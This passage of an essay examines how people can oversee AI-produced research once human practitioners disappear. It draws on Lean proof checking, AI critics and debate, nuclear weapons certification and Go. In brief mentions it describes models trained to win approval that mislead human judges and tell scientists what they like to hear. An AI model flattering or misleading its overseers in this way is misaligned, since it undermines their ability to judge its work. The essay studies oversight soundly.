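### What a proof checker settles

A computer-checked proof is a much stronger outcome check than a set of tests, because it covers every case. But somebody still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c, and states that no power n above 2 satisfies

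aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

A careless version might let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a statement but reject any attempted proof.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean will accept its proof. Xena reports that OpenAI's October results included 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about one result in eight.

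Checking a long statement can take a lot of work. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem was provable, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made it false.

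OpenAI's proof on quantum Yang–Mills theory is an example of how practitioners judge AI-produced work. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", concerns the lowest energy that the theory's particles can have, and was still open in late November. OpenAI sent the 1,147-page proof to a panel of five outside physicists and mathematicians. Its chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem.

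The committee did not have to follow all 1,147 pages. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They compared the definitions in the Lean code with those physicists and mathematicians use, and found that OpenAI's theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the object constructed in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

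They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on. A proof checker could not have detected this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas.

These judgements took different kinds of expertise. Devising a stronger test of whether something is Yang–Mills theory takes contributory expertise, since the judge has to produce new mathematics. Noticing missing credit takes thorough knowledge of who did what, which a special interactional expert might have. Collins, for example, probably knew the history of gravitational-wave detection better than many of its physicists did. The committee didn't have to discover the proof, or even read all of it, to make either judgement, which is encouraging for lapsed practitioners who remember what the theorems in their field should state.

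The volume of material was a problem here too. The committee had withheld the material during its review, which caused much controversy. On 25 November it released the rest of what OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. It has received several submissions from other people, and Douglas and colleagues say they cannot promise to review each one.

### Help from AI critics and debate

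If people are slow to find faults in AI work, other AI systems might find them. People would then only have to decide whether each reported fault is real, which is often easier than finding it. The physicists who set Astra's test had to make this kind of judgment when Astra pointed out their mistakes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code written by ChatGPT. The model caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its criticisms to the human ones in 63 per cent of cases. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs. The people were programmers who could read the code and judge whether a criticism was justified.

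Debate is meant for judges who cannot check the work themselves. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and attack each other's case, and the judge decides after reading the exchange. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with questions from the same collection of long passages that Wen and colleagues used. Human judges, who could not see the passage, were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. A weaker model as judge improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

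On the same kind of question, a model that had learned to win approval made people worse at judging, while two models arguing against each other made them much better. But the debaters could quote the passage, and the judges could see whether a quotation was genuine. A debate about a research plan has no such text to settle it, so the judge would have to decide whose prediction to believe.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about more contested subjects, such as Covid-19, on which many already held strong views. People were up to ten percentage points more accurate after reading a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. Those who started out sceptical of mainstream views gained less. Again, the researchers knew the right answers.

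How an AI assistant presents its help can affect how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, people checked facts in AI-written answers more accurately with help from an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Auditors had a related problem with valuation specialists, finding the specialists' conclusions easier to use than their caveats.

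Open-ended work is a harder test for AI critics. Kirgis and colleagues had told their agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, including a second agent that could see only the finished paper. This agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For instance, both it and Africa described one paper's chosen traits as "hand-picked". Someone with no knowledge of the subject would have reached the right verdict on both papers after reading those reviews.

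That is the best evidence so far that AI critics could help a non-practising judge assess research. But, as in the BMJ's trial, all the work deserved rejection, so a critic that rejected everything would have done as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A judge who consulted several critics would have had to know which to believe.

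The AI critics also failed to rank their objections by importance. Their reviews listed the faults that human experts considered fatal among many minor ones, and the agents responded to each by adding a caveat. Deciding which valid criticisms should end a project may be the part of judging that depends most on having done the work, because the judge has to know which weaknesses researchers can usually repair.

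Developers could try to teach critics this sense of importance by training them on experts' verdicts. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (James Evans, not Collins's co-author, 2026) gives an idea of how well that might work. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent preprints. Existing AI evaluators agreed only weakly with them. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings outperformed the strongest general models by up to 27 per cent and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers.

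But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and preferred probably true ideas to new ones. A critic trained on their ratings would presumably learn those preferences along with their expertise. A developer who then trained another model to satisfy that critic would be repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment with better-qualified raters, and the training would reward the model for telling scientists what they like to hear.

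## Oversight in fields where no human practises any more

The maintainers who refused AI's code write code themselves, and the physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem know the theory from working on it. If AI takes over such work entirely, people like them will retire without successors. Collins and Evans's ideas suggest an argument that people will then lose the ability to oversee open-ended work:

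- Open-ended work has no outcome check in time, so a person must judge its quality.
- Judging it well takes tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work or by talking for years with others who do it.
- A practice language, which carries much of that knowledge, stays sound only while some people practise.
- In some fields AI will do all the work, and the last people who did it themselves will retire.

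If all four premises are true, the field's later judges will know its vocabulary without understanding the work, and they will approve bad plans and reject good ones without noticing.

That conclusion is too strong, because judging depends only partly on tacit knowledge. General knowledge of how trials work was enough to find most of the errors planted in the BMJ's papers, even though reviewers usually missed them. Fields without practitioners would therefore lose some of their ability to judge, some much more than others. How much they lose depends largely on whether the premise about language is true, and that premise has been tested least.

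### Does a practice language need practitioners?

Collins and Evans hold that there can be no tennis language without tennis players. They infer that a fluent non-player's command of it would "atrophy, or become distorted" without regular contact with players. Goddiksen has challenged this, but Collins and Evans do not find the challenge convincing.

The claim about tennis concerns where a language comes from, so the language need not fail as soon as people stop playing. Historians still discuss medieval archery in detail, although nobody has fought a battle that way for centuries. But overseeing AI work in a field without human practitioners would be more like approving a new longbow tactic, which nobody asks those historians to do.

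Distortion would also be harder for a judge to recognise than atrophy. A judge whose command of the language had atrophied would struggle to follow a technical report and could at least notice the difficulty, but one whose command had become distorted would read the report easily and misunderstand it. Collins made this kind of mistake about wind and underground detectors and found it out only by asking around, which would be impossible in a field without practitioners.

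A field would lose its judges slowly at first, starting with the most experienced. Suppose that its practitioners are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 and all stop on the same day. Half of them will still be of working age 20 years later. After 30 years, only those who were under 35 when the work stopped will be left, and none of them will have practised for more than ten years.

### Nuclear weapons after the last test

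American nuclear weapons design is the nearest thing to a long-running experiment on this question. The United States last exploded a warhead in a test in 1992, yet it still certifies every year that its weapons are safe and reliable.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers for a 1995 study, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The designers used computer models of up to a million lines, which they called codes. One designer thought the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it.

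They filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which imperfections in a weapon mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 questions a month for each type of weapon about whether a nick or scratch on a component would affect it. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. Newcomers learned it by taking their predictions to older colleagues who had seen many tests. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and by one estimate the country had about fifty good designers.

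Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, concludes that people could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons, and so in a sense uninvent them. Some supporters of disarmament would welcome that loss. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

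The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Its scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. But they succeeded, and so did France and China, without much personal contact with anyone who had done it before. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first test worked. Able people with enough money can apparently recreate tacit knowledge without learning it from someone who has it.

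An American experiment in the 1960s supports this. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but never built it. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, experienced designers worked out the answer for them, and it also took experienced designers to judge the finished design credible.

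#### What replaced the tests

The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires the government to preserve the country's skills in designing and assessing nuclear weapons without underground tests. The directors of the weapons laboratories must report each year on whether they need a test to resolve any problem. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, its assessment takes nearly 14 months and more than 1,000 staff, and draws heavily on nearly 80 years of archived research and test results. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, three independent teams make their own assessments in case the main assessment has missed something.

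The laboratories also test parts of the physics in experiments, such as using lasers to reach temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, asked Congress for $4.6 billion for this research and computing in 2027 (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

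The directors have consistently found they do not need a nuclear test, as Senators Rosen and Heinrich (2025) pointed out after President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025. *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (Navy Times, 2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll took the same view in March.

This is encouraging but weak evidence against the claim that a practice language decays. Designers never stopped designing, calculating and working with the people who build warheads. The field lost its best outcome check, whereas AI could leave a field with its checks but no practitioners. The yearly certification is also the judges' own verdict, which no explosion has tested.

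The designers can still test a new code by checking whether it reproduces the results of old explosions. But one of them explained to MacKenzie and Spinardi that a test mostly gives a total, so several models may fit it equally well, and one of those models might be badly wrong in untested conditions. Warheads move further from the conditions of the old tests as they age or their designs change.

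Fewer people are also left who learned from tests. Someone who joined a laboratory at 25 in 1982, and finished ten years of training just as testing stopped, would be 69 in 2026. Before long, no working designer will have checked a prediction of their own against a full explosion.

Experts dispute how much this matters, and the people who know most have interests at stake. When MacKenzie and Spinardi did their interviews, many designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a reason to stress skills that only testing could teach. The two sociologists considered this and noted that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. The laboratories now receive billions of dollars for the science that replaced testing, which gives them a reason to express confidence in it. Much of the public argument concerns other issues, such as a warning, reported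 by Losey (2025) in *Experts*, that other countries would respond to American tests with their own and use them to catch up.

Designers may soon have to judge new weapons as well as certify old ones, which would be harder. Williams told Congress that the NNSA would no longer be only a "scientific stewardship organization" and that it intends to demonstrate new kinds of weapon within two years. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against such work, reports that the agency has begun to use AI throughout design and production, and that two of the laboratories have made their design calculations 20 times faster. It also reports that the agency says its biggest obstacle is finding enough staff. A small group of reviewers would then have many more designs to assess.

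#### Making things again after a long gap

Production is a better test of the claim, because in some cases the work did stop. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that a plant in Tennessee could again make an alloy used in the cases inside warheads. Until then, the country had relied on a limited supply of old material. Before the NNSA gave its approval, experts from Los Alamos and Livermore evaluated the manufacturing process and the finished alloy. Nobody had run the process for 20 years, but the experts worked in a neighbouring field and could test the metal.

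The NNSA had more trouble remaking a material code-named Fogbank. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had left. When the plant tried again, the material did not come out right. Los Alamos traced the fault to a modern purification step, which removed an impurity that the original process had depended on. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered, just as some builders of the TEA laser had not known why they used a short lead.

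Nobody could have found the fault in the new Fogbank process by comparing it with the old instructions, because the purer ingredient would have looked like an improvement. Tests on the finished material exposed the problem. If Fogbank had been open-ended work, a fluent judge would probably have approved the mistake.

Tritium is a more encouraging case. Warheads need fresh supplies of this gas because it decays, but the United States stopped making it in 1988 and did not start again until 2003. According to Williams, annual production rose from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025. The new tritium came from a different kind of reactor, and engineers could measure the output, so they probably needed less of the earlier workers' knowledge.

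### Players who study stronger machines

Chess and Go show how far practitioners can judge work much better than their own, but not what happens when practice ends, because millions of people still play.

Human experts may at first misjudge AI-produced work. In 2016, in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that a strong human player would hardly ever choose. Professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. If AlphaGo had needed the commentators' approval for each move, they might well have rejected this one.

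Go players later learned a good deal from Go programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after AlphaGo's success. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those improved too. Some of the improvement may come from memorising what programs do in the opening, which would raise the ratings without improving anyone's judgement.

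Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess players ideas that the program AlphaZero used and that human games did not seem to contain (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). They gave four of the world's best players positions that depended on these ideas, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then gave them new positions. All four did better on the new positions. With four players, the result shows only that the strongest human experts can learn some of a machine's ideas.

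Some chess moves are known to be correct although hardly anyone can explain them. Computers have worked out the best play in every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these the winning side needs more than 500 moves. A grandmaster who looks at a move from the middle of such a sequence cannot say why it is better than another, but can know from the computer's solution that it wins.

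Machines that play better than any human can still make mistakes that a human can understand. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 games out of 15. He built a loose ring of stones around one of the program's groups while making distracting moves elsewhere, and KataGo did not respond until too late to a danger that an ordinary player would have seen. But professionals had studied with such programs for years without discovering this weakness. Another program, trained to look for KataGo's faults, found it.

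So strong players can learn from better machines, and can recognise some of the machines' mistakes when something points them out. But these players kept playing and could see who won each game, advantages that most judges of AI-produced work will lack.

### What could take the practitioners' place

Outcome checks may make up for the missing practitioners, but only if they are available before the decision, they cover what people care about, and people can choose and interpret them without doing the work themselves. Formal mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions, although the Yang–Mills committee needed expert knowledge to find that OpenAI's theorem was slightly too weak. Future mathematicians might keep that knowledge fairly well, because much of it consists of written definitions. Chess meets the conditions completely, much software meets them when the tests are thorough, and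 alloy-making meets them if somebody knows which properties to measure.

Research planning has no ready-made check, and neither does deciding whether an ageing warhead would work or whether 9 or 10 per cent is the right discount rate. Organisations can create checks for some of this work. For example, a funder could require every research plan to predict a result that will arrive within a month, and continue paying only if the prediction comes true. That would favour projects with quick results, so it would suit some sciences much better than others.

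AI critics could also replace the practitioners. A critic needs to notice faults that the author missed, and it is doubtful that it will when both come from the same model. Someone who has never practised then has to be able to confirm each fault. That is possible if the critic reports an input that makes a program crash, or an illegal step in a calculation, but much harder if it says that a line of research will probably fail. The critics in Kirgis and colleagues' study also failed to say which of their objections were fatal, and a judge who has never practised would find that hard to work out.

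People might also stay fluent by talking with AI systems that do the work. Collins and Evans's claim requires contact with "those who engage in the practices", wording that doesn't exclude machines. Collins would presumably object that a machine does not belong to the community whose language it uses. Either way, the AI system would have to describe what it really does in terms that people can learn. Moshkovitz got a usable answer when she questioned a model about the Unique Games proof, but she had worked on the problem for years and knew what to ask.

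Even if the AI systems talked clearly and honestly, the judges would learn their standards from the systems they were supposed to judge. Aviation regulators who deal mainly with manufacturers tend to take on the manufacturers' assumptions, and a judge whose only colleagues were AI systems would have no one else to compare those systems with.

No field yet depends on this arrangement, but researchers could test it in a field where humans still practise, such as software design. They could recruit two groups of newcomers. One group would spend a year talking with human designers and the other with AI systems that do the same work, and neither would write any code. Both groups would then look for planted flaws in a set of designs. If the second group found as many as the first, the argument about decay would be much weaker, since machines could maintain the field's specialist language.

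### What it would cost to keep human judges

Where none of these conditions holds, people would have to keep human judgement alive on purpose, or keep AI out of the work.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve of working practitioners | Training, salaries and real work for them to do | Weapons laboratories have kept designers for over 30 years without tests, but nobody can fully check their judgement |
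| Required practice by hand | Working time and slower output | Pilots keep most of their hand-flying skill, but nobody has measured the effect on judging others' work |
| Trial tasks with known answers | Practitioners' time to write them | Planted errors have revealed how much reviewers miss |
| Limiting AI to work that people can check | AI's help with everything else | Checks work well in mathematics, but it is unclear whether organisations would keep to the limit |

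A reserve of practitioners need not be large. Suppose a field wants 50 fully trained practitioners, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for 30. It has to recruit 50/30, or about 1.7 people a year, and will have about 17 in training at any time, for a total of about 67. If Collins and Evans are right that people can learn a practice language through talk, these 67 could keep a much larger number of managers and reviewers fluent in it.

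The reserve's salaries would be a small expense for most industries, but giving its members real work would be harder. People who solve only practice problems will not learn what goes wrong in a large project, and if AI does the same work better and more cheaply, no customer will pay for theirs. Governments pay weapons designers because they want the weapons. They may be less willing to pay programmers or actuaries mainly to keep up their skills.

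Requiring everyone to practise a little is easier to arrange. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the stars) in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. The US Merchant Marine Academy had taught it throughout, so there were still people who could teach it.

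The Navy wanted celestial navigation more as a backup for its satellites than as a way to judge them, though an officer who can work out a position from the stars can also notice when the satellite reading is wrong. This worked because navigation is a small skill with a definite answer. A programmer who writes code by hand one day a week would presumably remember what bugs look like, but might never again face the decisions that shape a large system. Casner and colleagues' tests of 747 pilots suggest the same problem, since the pilots were weakest at the skills that required them to work out what was happening.

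Trial tasks are useful whatever else an organisation does, because they show whether its judges are getting worse. The tasks could be old projects whose outcomes are known, as when weapons designers run a new code on old tests, or new work with planted flaws. An organisation would need many of them. A judge who catches 14 flaws out of 20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 85 per cent, so one session could not distinguish a fairly poor judge from a very good one. The tasks would also go out of date as AI systems started to make new kinds of mistake. If AI wrote replacements, somebody would have to confirm that each planted flaw was really a flaw.

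Limiting AI to checkable work avoids the problem of judgement without solving it. The rule would exclude little in a field where most work can be checked, but elsewhere a company that followed it would fall behind competitors that did not. Someone would also have to decide what counts as checked. The Lean code for some of OpenAI's October theorems, for example, did not state the main result. A milder rule would let AI do open-ended work in small steps that people can reverse, which would limit the damage from a bad judgement before its results are known.

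These measures have different deadlines. An organisation can restrict AI at any time, but this will not easily restore a skill if nobody remembers how to do the work. A reserve has to start while experienced people can still train it. Trial tasks also depend on practitioners, as do the records that would help people recover a lost skill. The plant that made Fogbank kept few such records, and the people who could have written them had left by the time it needed them.
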